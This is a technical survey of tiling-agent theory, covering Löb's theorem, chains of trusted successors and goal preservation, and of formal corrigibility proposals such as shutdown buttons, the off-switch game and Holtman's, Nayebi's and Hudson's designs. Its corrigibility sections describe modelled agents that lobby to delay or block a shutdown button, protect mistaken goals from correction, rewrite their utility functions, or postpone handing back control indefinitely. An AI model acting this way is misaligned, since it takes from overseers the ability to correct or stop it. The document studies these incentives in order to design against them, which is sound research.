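The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If T proves S, then P." Logicians construct such sentences by coding statements as numbers. Assume that T proves the trust statement "if T proves P, then P". T can then carry out every step of the following argument.

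1. Suppose that T proves S. A program can check that proof, so T also proves that T proves S.
2. Putting this together with S itself, T proves P.
3. By the trust statement, P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if T proves S, then P. That is exactly the sentence S, so T has now proved S.
5. T can check this proof too, so it proves that T proves S. Together with S, this gives P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, the trust statement amounts to the claim that T is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

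For the reactor, let P be "switching off the cooling leads to G". If the parent could prove that the successor's proofs about this action are reliable, T would prove that switching off the cooling keeps the reactor from overheating. The same holds for every other action, so if a parent can trust a successor that uses the same theory, that theory permits every action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

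The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic, in logics of knowledge and belief. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) explains that Löb's theorem holds in such a logic when the agent can form sentences that refer to themselves, believes whatever the logic proves, draws conclusions from its beliefs, and believes that it has the beliefs it has. The standard logics of belief also include an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that once such an agent can form self-referring sentences, the logic proves that it does believe one. The usual logics of knowledge fail in a similar way, and the paper proposes two logics with weaker axioms that avoid the problem.

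### Why the chain of successors ends

A parent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can prove that T₂ is sound, so it can build an agent that uses T₂. That agent can build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₀, and the series ends there.

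Starting with an agent at a higher level only delays the end of the chain. Ordinals continue the whole numbers past infinity, with ω coming after all the finite numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. An agent at level ω can build a successor at any finite level, say one million, but after that the chain can have at most a million further successors. In general, an agent at level α can build one at level β only if β is smaller than α. Because the ordinals are well founded, every such chain stops after finitely many successors.

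Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compare this to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens each time a cell divides. A ranking function is usually welcome because it proves that a program will finish, but here it proves that trust will run out. The goal is safe throughout, since every agent in the chain acts only on proofs of G. But each generation can justify less than the one before, until the last can't justify a successor.

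### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give two constructions in which every agent can build another.

One is an endless sequence of theories, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, in which each proves that the next is sound. Uₙ consists of PA and the axiom that if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is sound. ZFC is the set theory on which most of mathematics rests, and it is far stronger than PA. For any particular n, PA can check mechanically that n encodes no such proof, so Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is sound. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n at once.

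The theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they aren't sound. Löb's reasoning, carried out inside each theory, shows that such a sequence could not continue if the condition held for every n. Each theory therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and hence that ZFC contains a contradiction. An agent in this chain can always build a successor, but it holds this false belief about ZFC and may act on proofs that depend on it.

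Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a repair worked out with Paul Christiano. Each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, and with this weaker guarantee all the theories are sound as long as ZFC is consistent. Proving consistency is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world". Suppose a successor proved that an action would never destroy the world, but the action did destroy it at some time t. If the world is computable, the successor's theory could also prove that the world was destroyed, by calculating events up to time t. The theory would then be inconsistent, contradicting the parent's proof that it is consistent.

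Each theory in this sequence is still weaker than the one before, because its predecessor can prove its consistency and it can't. Fallenstein shows that the loss is small. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and this ordinal never rises along the sequence. Since it can fall only finitely many times, all the theories from some point on have the same ordinal. Well-foundedness therefore limits how much strength the agents lose, rather than how many agents there can be, as it did in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first chain.

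The other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for a whole number that no axiom specifies. The agent acts only on a proof that the world will be safe for κ steps. Under an extra axiom, if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. This allows the agent to trust its own theory in a slightly weakened form.

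Suppose building a successor takes one step, and the parent can prove that this step is safe. The successor will act only on a proof that the world will be safe for κ steps from then on. The extra axiom lets the parent conclude that the world will be safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step it took to build the successor gives κ steps, which is what the parent had to prove. The successor uses the same theory and the same rule, so it can build its own successor in the same way.

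The drawback is that the agent cares only about the next κ steps. It cannot prove that its successors will stay reliable after that, and its rule for acting ignores the possibility that they might not. The argument works whatever number κ stands for, so people outside the system can conclude that the world is safe for n steps for every n, and therefore always safe. But the goal can be stated in this form only if any failure would show up within some finite number of steps.

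### Acting on what is provable

Löb's theorem also gets in the way of much simpler kinds of trust. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine that may act once it has proved a sentence A. It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable, but it can't infer that A is true. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, although it already knows that the proof will pass.

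One could allow the machine to act on "A is provable" as well as on A. This works for the assistant, but not when the machine needs to know that something holds for every number n and has proved only that each case is provable. A theory that could always pass from "each case is provable" to "every case is true" would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The theory can prove that, for every number n, the statement "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. If n encodes no such proof, a mechanical check confirms this, and if n does encode one, the theory proves everything, including this statement. The theory could then conclude that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent.

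Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. Every true sentence in the system is assertible, but the axioms don't allow A to be inferred from "A is assertible". For sentences that involve assertibility, Weaver also drops the rule that every sentence is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system can prove without contradiction that all its theorems are assertible. If A is enough to permit an action, so is "A is assertible", which resolves both of the machine's difficulties.

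Letting a second agent act on its own is harder, because the first agent has to approve every judgement the second might make. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

Weaver also constructs an endless chain of agents that do act. Agent i must prove that its action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over. With two layers, for example, the claim is "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". Each added layer weakens the claim. The axioms set κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on, without the κ's ever reaching zero. Each successor therefore has to meet a slightly stricter standard than its builder, and the builder can approve it.

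Ordinary whole numbers can't count down forever. The axioms are nevertheless consistent, because any contradiction would follow from finitely many of them, and any finite part of the list describes an ordinary countdown from a large enough number. The chain never ends because its countdown runs through "nonstandard" numbers, which are not well founded and so can decrease forever. Weaver thinks the problem in its present form is unlikely to have a standard solution.

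### The procrastination paradox

A different problem arises with goals that require something to happen eventually. Suppose the goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. Each agent can press it or leave the job to a successor, and each fully trusts the next. The first agent reasons that its successor will act only if it has proved that somebody will press the button, and that whatever the successor proves is true. It concludes that somebody will press the button even if it doesn't, so it builds the successor and leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

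jessicata, in a comment on LessWrong, concludes that an endless chain of agents that trust each other in this way is unsound, because it proves that somebody will press the button. In Lyapunov's terms, the agents have shown that the situation never gets worse, but not that it gets any closer to the goal. A ranking function would fix this. If the first agent allows 50 more successors, and each must allow fewer than its builder did, one of them will have no successor left to pass the job to.

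Discounting can also help, as jessicata suggests. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, leaving it to a successor is worth at most 0.9, so the first agent presses it. Reasoning with probabilities doesn't help by itself. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes how agents that reason this way can all be certain that somebody will press the button, each because the next agent is certain of it, even though none of them ever presses it.

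An agent whose goal is to eventually return control to its owners could postpone doing so forever in the same way. A proof that every successor shares the goal would not reveal the problem, because every successor does share it.

### Comparing a successor with its builder

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post by the user cousin_it, reduces the tiling problem to a small model. Somebody either offers a program chocolate or shows it the source code of another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. A program is a winner if it accepts chocolate, every successor it accepts also accepts chocolate, every successor they accept does too, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. The program can find out whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves any given statement.

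A natural design is a program that accepts chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when PA proves that the successor is a winner. This program is a winner if PA is sound, but it can't accept a copy of itself. If it is a winner, it never accepts a program that refuses chocolate, so PA never proves the false claim that such a program is a winner. If PA could prove that the original program is a winner, it could therefore also prove its own consistency.

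Relaxing the test carelessly can make it useless. Suppose program X accepts Y whenever PA proves the sentence "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". By the definition of a winner, if X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y is a winner. So PA proves that if this sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the sentence itself, whatever Y is, so X accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate.

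In the post's solution, X accepts Y only if PA proves that L(Y) ≥ L(X), meaning that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. Here L(X) is the number of programs in the shortest chain of successors that starts with X and ends with a refusal of chocolate. A program that refuses chocolate has L = 1, one that accepts such a program has L at most 2, and a winner has infinite L.

This makes X a winner. If L(X) were finite, the shortest chain to a refusal would pass through some successor Y with L(Y) = L(X) − 1, because X accepts chocolate. But X accepts Y only if PA proves that L(Y) is at least L(X). If PA is sound, that contradicts L(Y) = L(X) − 1, so L(X) is infinite. X also accepts itself, because PA proves that L(X) is at least L(X), and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

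The quantity 1/L behaves much like a Lyapunov function. It is 0 for winners and positive for losers, and it never rises from X to a successor that X accepts. Nobody has to compute it, because X needs only a proof about how two values compare. But people have to trust that PA is sound, which PA can't prove, and they have to define losing precisely. For an agent's goal, defining losing is the problem of writing down the reference goal.

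Another proposal, which the post attributes to Wei, accepts Y if PA proves that Y accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. The post describes a program that passes the comparison of steps but fails this test.

The forum post *Working through a small tiling result*, from May 2025, changes the definition of a good program. A program is good if it accepts chocolate and Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that every successor it accepts is good. A program that accepts chocolate and only provably good successors is then good by definition, so PA can prove that it is good, and the program accepts itself as a successor. This guarantee is weaker because it is about what PA proves. To conclude that all the successors actually accept chocolate, one must trust PA at every step in the chain. The method also rejects some harmless successors, such as one that looks for a proof that a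 proof exists, and the author calls the method brittle.

A commenter there asked whether a very high probability of success would be enough. It would be if the risk fell quickly enough from one generation to the next. If the chance of failure is 1% in the first generation and halves in each later one, the total risk is at most 2%, however long the chain. If the risk stayed constant, a long enough chain would almost certainly fail. The author replied that we would still need a reason to trust the probabilities on the questions that matter for safety.

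### A child that ranks below its parent

In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) finds a decreasing ordinal without assuming that agents act on proofs. The theorem concerns idealised artificial general intelligences that are truthful (everything they know is true) and know every logical consequence of what they know.

The measure uses computer programs that print other programs. A program is an ordinal notation if everything it prints is an ordinal notation. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0, and one that prints only that program stands for 1. A program that prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. In general, a notation stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints. An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs the agent knows to be notations.

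If a truthful agent X creates a truthful agent Y, and X knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful, then X's rank is higher than Y's. To see why, imagine ordering Y to list, forever, every program that it knows to be an ordinal notation. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that prints exactly this list. Since X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything on the list is a notation, and therefore that P is one too. P stands for the smallest ordinal above all those with notations on the list, which is Y's rank. X's rank is above every ordinal for which it knows a notation, so it is above Y's.

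X never has to run Y, so it doesn't matter if simulating Y would take too long. The theorem also covers an agent that rewrites itself, with the old version as the parent and the new one as the child. Because the ordinals are well founded, there can be no endless chain of truthful agents in which each creates the next and knows the next one's code and that it is truthful.

One objection is that a program can print a copy of itself, and a copy can't rank below the original. Alexander answers that an agent that knows its own code can print the copy but can't know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would know that it was truthful itself. But a version of Gödel's theorem shows that an idealised truthful agent can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

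The theorem doesn't apply if two agents build a child together and each keeps its part of the code secret. If the parents trust each other, both can trust the child even though neither knows its full code, so the child may outrank either of them. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin law, an old biological principle that no species can keep reproducing forever without crosses between individuals. But if a single agent created both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would still rank below that common ancestor.

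The endless chains of theories don't contradict this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents are not truthful, because they believe that ZFC is inconsistent. Fallenstein's agents know only that the next theory is consistent, which is much less than knowing that everything it proves is true.

Alexander suggests that people could limit how far AI reproduces by creating only one such agent, or by keeping different agents apart. This would be a weak safeguard. Alexander notes that a child with a lower rank can still be faster and better at practical tasks, and the theorem doesn't stop an agent from building a child that it can't prove truthful. The rank measures mathematical knowledge, not goals. A truthful agent can have any goal, so the goal could change in every generation even if the ranks fell as the theorem requires.

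### Replacing proof with expected value

Löb's theorem is about proof, but agents can also decide by weighing probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They use this to prove that certain agents have no incentive to modify themselves, in a paper that the 2026 note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* cites as DHR25.

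The agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In each situation, they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. For example, suppose somebody who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. But an ordinary agent that sees heads has nothing left to gain by paying, so it refuses. It would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

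If the agent chooses its whole policy at once, the proof is short and needs only a fairness assumption, that the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it. But an agent that has planned every decision in advance isn't trusting a later version of itself, so this proof doesn't meet the Vingean principle.

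The main theorem concerns agents that make each choice separately, without knowing what they will choose elsewhere. It needs five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each self-modification fixes one other decision and can't force further self-modifications |
| Fairness | A self-modification is worth as much as pretending to make it and then taking the action it would have forced |
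| Faith in joint argmax | The agent values "whichever action turns out best" at least as highly as the best action itself |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that its best choice in one situation stays the same when it also considers its best choice in another |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its own decision rule |

Suppose an agent considers rewiring itself today so that it will press a green button tomorrow. By fairness, this is worth as much as pretending to rewire itself today and pressing green tomorrow. That pair can't be worth more than the best pair of an ordinary action today and any action tomorrow. By faith in joint argmax, the agent can get at least the value of that best pair by taking the best ordinary action today and whichever action turns out best tomorrow. By the last two assumptions, the agent is certain it will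 make that choice tomorrow anyway. So rewiring itself is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

An agent can fail to coordinate with itself even in simple cases. Suppose it presses a button twice and doesn't remember its other choice. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability p, then red is worth 5p and green is worth 10(1 − p), so red looks better whenever p is above two-thirds. An agent with such beliefs can end up with only $5, and it would gain by rewriting itself to press green.

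Demski and colleagues consider faith in joint argmax a strong assumption, because it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also acknowledge that the proof relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about its own probabilities.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* covers the case where the assumptions hold only approximately. If the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, no self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. Errors in coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its own procedure are added to this bound, and the proof never multiplies one error by another. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005 would allow a preference for self-modification of at most 0.035.

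The note also shows that, under further assumptions, an agent that learns can make the average of these errors tend to zero over time. Large errors can still keep occurring forever. For example, an error of 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on averages about 0.01 over the first 1,024 rounds, and the average tends to zero after that. An agent that strongly prefers to modify itself in just one round with a large error may make a change that it can't undo.

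One version of the result assumes that the agent's choices in different situations are statistically independent. Another drops this assumption but requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent never has to carry out an irreversible self-modification, because pretending to do so provides the same information. But if its ordinary actions include disabling a safety system, it would have to try that repeatedly.

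The theorem also allows some drift, because it shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. The agent may still choose a self-modification that is worth exactly as much as the best ordinary action. The theorem holds for any utility function, so it would protect a bad goal as well as a good one.

Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems will eventually help with corrigibility, which they describe as an AI trusting people enough not to interfere when they modify it. In the current theorem, both decisions use the same utility function and prior beliefs, but people and an AI may share neither. The 2026 note has a similar gap for successors, because its results require the modified agent to keep using its builder's estimates. It is an open question what happens when a successor learns its own estimates, as a new model does when a company trains it to replace an old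 one.

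## Expected-utility models of goal preservation and corrigibility

The theorem of Demski and colleagues refines an older and simpler argument. An expected-utility agent has a utility function, which assigns a number, called a utility, to every way events could go. The agent takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind will try to keep its utility function. If it changed its goal, its later self would work towards something else and probably achieve less of what the agent wants now. The agent would therefore reject the change, because it evaluates the change by its current goal.

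If the argument is right, intelligent agents that evaluate their future in a certain way will preserve their goals without being specifically designed to. Those agents will also have a reason to resist correction.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives an early proof that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly raises its expected utility.

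*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways an agent might evaluate a change to itself. Its example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that gives everything the maximum score of 1.

Suppose the agent expects to earn 0.5 per move if it keeps its goal. If it makes the change, it will stop caring which moves it plays, and its moves will earn only 0.1 each by the original goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning 1 on every move is worth 10. The table shows how each kind of agent values the two options, counting from the next move.

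| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Keep the goal | Change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might then care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, which could make it hard for people to stop. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro expected.

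For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal by the first utility function, every later policy the agent adopts acts equally well by that function. At each step, adopting a policy that would act worse after some possible observation would give the agent lower expected utility than keeping the old policy, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. The result covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random, whereas the earlier proof showed only that some optimal policy does not modify itself.

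The theorem assumes that the agent knows how its actions will change it. It doesn't rule out the agent hacking the chess program to report false wins, because that changes what the agent observes and leaves its utility function alone. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in the model, because a standard learning algorithm follows a single fixed policy, the rule that turns its whole history into its next action. The theorem therefore covers changes an agent chooses to make, but not drift that training causes.

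Under the theorem, the agent's loss, which is the gap between the best value available by its first goal and the value of what it does, starts at zero and stays at zero. The theorem does not cover an agent whose loss starts slightly above zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1 that occurs 44 steps from now counts for less than 0.01 today. An agent whose plan is within 0.01 of the best possible could therefore plan to abandon its first goal at step 44, if the loss at that step were no more than 1.

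### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that applies a test of this kind to every change in its own code. The machine starts with a problem solver that deals with the outside world, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the machine's hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. The proof searcher looks for a rewriting program and a proof that running it now would bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine runs the program, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher.

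Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching for a better rewrite, so an accepted rewrite must also have higher expected utility than continuing to search. In his main theorem, Schmidhuber calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal in this sense, provided that the axioms are consistent. If the axioms are also true, no accepted rewrite can make the machine's expected utility lower than it would have been without the rewrite. The score is therefore monotone by construction, but only when comparing two futures from the same moment. Expected utility can still fall over time if the world turns out to offer less utility than the machine expected.

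The machine uses its utility function to evaluate each rewrite, and it can rewrite that function too. Schmidhuber allows this if the new utility function is provably better according to the old one. Suppose that a machine expects 10 units of utility by its present goal. An outsider offers it 15 units by that goal now if it adopts the outsider's goal, after which it will gain nothing more by the old one. Accepting raises its expected utility by the old goal from 10 to 15, so the machine accepts and no longer has that goal.

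One worry is that later rewrites might undo the benefit of the first. Schmidhuber replies that the first proof must already take them into account. This protects the expected score as long as the axioms are right. But if the outsider never pays, the machine has no reason to restore its old goal, because it now judges every rewrite by the new one.

The machine may also delete its proof searcher, and the test with it, in an environment where it gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. It must skip any improvement it can't prove useful, and the Löbian obstacle makes such proofs hard when the new version would also act on proofs.

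### Why a stable goal resists correction

A realistic agent protects whatever goal it starts with, even a wrong one. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers made a mistake in the utility function and later wanted to fix it, the agent would resist. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned from people, the agent would want to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

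*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates this conflict in a car factory. An agent runs the factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars per step. Its reward is 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The public gradually turns against petrol cars, and after six steps people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

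The agent earns 20 per step from petrol cars before the button is pressed and 10 per step from electric cars afterwards. Delaying the press by one step therefore gains it 10, while lobbying loses it only 2. When each act of lobbying delayed the press by two steps, the simulated agent lobbied every other step from step six. This kept anyone from ever pressing the button, although the agent would have obeyed it.

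Adjusting the rewards can remove the incentive to lobby, but only at one exact value. In another set of runs, with weaker lobbying, Holtman varied the reward for electric cars after the button press. At 2 the agent did not lobby, because it lost nothing from the press. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

The five criteria of Soares et al. rule out both kinds of lobbying, because a corrigible agent must not try to prevent or cause the button press. It must shut down when somebody presses the button, and build only sub-agents and successors that do the same. Otherwise, it must pursue its normal goal, so that it remains useful.

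An agent might also accept shutdown because it is unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the off-switch game. The agent tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Carrying out the plan is then worth 2 on average. If the person knows which case is true and stops a bad plan, letting the person decide is worth 6 on average, so the agent does that.

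Waiting beats the best alternative by 4 here. Suppose the agent then receives evidence that is equally likely to raise the probability of a good plan to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3. At 0.9, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 8. At 0.3, waiting is worth 3 and switching off is worth 0. The advantage of waiting is now either 1 or 3, so its average has fallen from 4 to 2. This happens in general, because evidence helps the agent choose well on its own but doesn't improve the choices of a person who already knows whether the plan is good. The advantage of waiting is a supermartingale, but the agent's owners want it to stay high, because it is the agent's reason to defer to them.

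A fallible overseer further weakens the agent's reason to wait. If the person misjudges the plan 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, no more than acting. The model also assumes that the agent and the person share a payoff, which is hard to achieve. Rubi Hudson, in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes getting an agent to aim at a person's utility as a difficult open problem. Holtman, Nayebi and Hudson each propose a design that does not assume a shared payoff.

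### Compensating the agent for a correction

Holtman's design adds a safety layer to the agent's utility function. It uses an idea of Stuart Armstrong's to make the agent work out the correct balance itself when people press the button, so designers don't have to find the exact reward in advance.

In the factory, this amounts to a one-off bonus equal to what the agent loses when the button is pressed. If that happens after step six, 19 steps remain. Ignoring discounting, the agent would have earned 380 in those steps from petrol cars and will now earn 190 from electric ones, so the bonus is 190. Its total is then 120 + 190 + 190 = 500, the same as if nobody had pressed the button. This holds whenever the button is pressed, so lobbying for or against a press would only lower the total by 2.

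Holtman proves that the layer works as intended for utility-maximising agents of any ability in a large class of "non-hostile" universes, where nothing is strong enough to break the layer. These agents meet all five criteria and a sixth that the paper adds. Because the layer is part of what the agent maximises, the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of it, so the tendency to preserve a goal supports correction.

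The balance has to be accurate, especially for a more capable agent. If each act of lobbying delays the press by two steps, lobbying becomes worthwhile again once the bonus is more than 10% too small. An agent that could block the press permanently for the same 2 units of utility would do so if the bonus were just over 1% too small. An agent that is exactly indifferent to the press also has no reason to repair a broken button, because the repair would only lower its expected utility. Holtman notes that follow-up work describes an agent that provably meets all the criteria but is still less corrigible than is ideal.

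### Five ranked utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent a positive reason to defer. Its first theorem concerns a single round of the off-switch game in which neither side can observe everything and the agent can send messages. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, and the weights below are one possible choice.

| Utility | How the assistant scores | Range | Weight |
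|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | −1 to 1 | 10 |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 8 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | −1 to 1 | 6 |
| Caution | A penalty for changing how achievable various other objectives are | −1 to 0 | 5 |
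| Task | Its usefulness at the task | −B to B | 1 |

The gaps between the weights must be large enough that no gain on a lower utility can make up for a loss on a higher one. Let B be 1, and let c_min be −0.5, meaning that any caution penalty that occurs is at least half a point. Nayebi's three conditions then hold:

- The first weight must exceed the third, plus half the fourth, plus B times the fifth: 10 > 6 + 2.5 + 1 = 9.5.
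- The third must exceed half the fourth plus B times the fifth: 6 > 2.5 + 1 = 3.5.
- The fourth must exceed 2B/|c_min| times the fifth: 5 > 4.

Under these conditions, every optimal assistant waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then pursues its task. The proof compares the worst case for waiting with the best case for acting without approval. An assistant that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, and one that acts without approval scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting wins by at least 1. The same method gives a margin of 5 for telling the truth and 0.5 for caution.

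These margins also limit the damage from imperfect learning. If the assistant acts without approval with probability P, this costs it at least 1 × P in expected utility. A planner that is nearly optimal can't lose much, so P must be small. Let ε be the planning error plus four times the error in the learned utility. The probability of any failure is then at most

ε × (1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5) = 3.2ε.

If both errors are 0.01, ε is 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05, and the bound is 0.16.

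This is a demanding standard of accuracy. The weighted sum can range from −30 to 17, so an error of 0.01 is about one part in 5,000 of that range. Even that error allows a 16% chance of failure. If both errors are 0.0625, the bound reaches 1 and rules nothing out. Nayebi's abstract describes learning each utility to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. A model that is accurate on average but badly wrong in one rare situation would not meet that requirement.

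Because the assistant defers, it also relies on the overseer to prevent harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. For instance, a fully corrigible assistant can do harm every time if the overseer approves everything.

### How the guarantee weakens over many rounds

Nayebi extends the theorem to T rounds, in which the assistant discounts later rounds by a factor γ. An unsafe act might now lead to higher utility in later rounds, so each margin must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the largest possible size of one round's weighted sum. With the weights above, S is 30 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ must be below 1/121, which means the assistant would have to give the next round less than 1% of the weight of the present one.

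Better weights don't help much. Nayebi estimates that suitable weights can satisfy the condition for γ up to 0.2 when c_min is −0.5. But the calculation raises the fourth weight and doesn't account for the three weights that must stay above it. The conditions require the first four weights to total more than 4.5 times the fourth, so γ must be below 1/19. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but doesn't derive the resulting bound.

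The bound on the probability of failure in round t, counting from 0, is proportional to 1/γᵗ, and the theorem adds up these bounds over all the rounds. With γ = 0.005 and the same errors of 0.01, the bound is 0.34 for the first round and about 67 for the second, so the total for two rounds is far above 1 and gives no information. Keeping the total below 1 for ten rounds would require a combined error below about 3 × 10⁻²².

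The reason is the same one that weakened the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. The planning error measures how far the whole plan falls short of optimal when evaluated from the start, and a failure in a late round adds almost nothing to it. A planner can therefore be nearly optimal and still have a high probability of failing in a late round. If the errors are exactly zero, the probability of failure is zero in every round.

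Nothing in the proof reduces an error once it has occurred. The proof takes one round at a time, compares the assistant with a corrected version of itself, and adds up the probabilities across rounds. Even if the single-round bound of 0.16 held in every round, the total would exceed 1 after seven rounds.

The multi-round theorem includes a quantity that resembles a certificate, Nayebi's control meter, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as people lose control of the assistant. Under the theorem, the meter is a supermartingale if no failure occurs. However, this follows from Nayebi's definition of corrigibility, which forbids any move that raises the expected meter above what doing nothing would give. The listed failures are acting without approval, lying and causing side effects, and the proof does not show that avoiding them keeps the meter from rising.

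The theorem states that the probability that the meter exceeds a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Since λ is at most 1, this bound is never below about 0.61, and for 100 rounds at λ = 1 it is 0.995. In the 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi describes the meter as a mathematical device used only for the proof.

A quantity that people could measure, and that provably never rose on average, would support a much stronger conclusion. If such a quantity starts at 0.1 and never goes below zero, the gambler's argument used for random systems shows that it has at most a 10% chance of reaching 1, however many rounds there are.

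### Acting as if the update would not happen

Hudson's construction turns almost any goal into a corrigible one. Suppose an agent has to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. The direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses the request and 5 on average if it accepts. A detour to a button that blocks all requests is worth 9.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the transformed goal |
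|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Detour to the button, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept requests | 9 | 10 |

The transformation first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it gains nothing from the detour. It then rewards each action with the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, and adds a small bonus, here 1, for accepting them. Finally, it makes the agent care only about the reward for its present action. The agent's best choice is then to take the direct route and accept any request.

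Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if its goal were certain to survive every update sent through the designated channels. In the main theorem, Hudson proves that the transformed goal has this property, provided that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. This holds because the reward depends only on what would happen if the agent refused updates, so whether updates take effect can't change the ranking of its actions.

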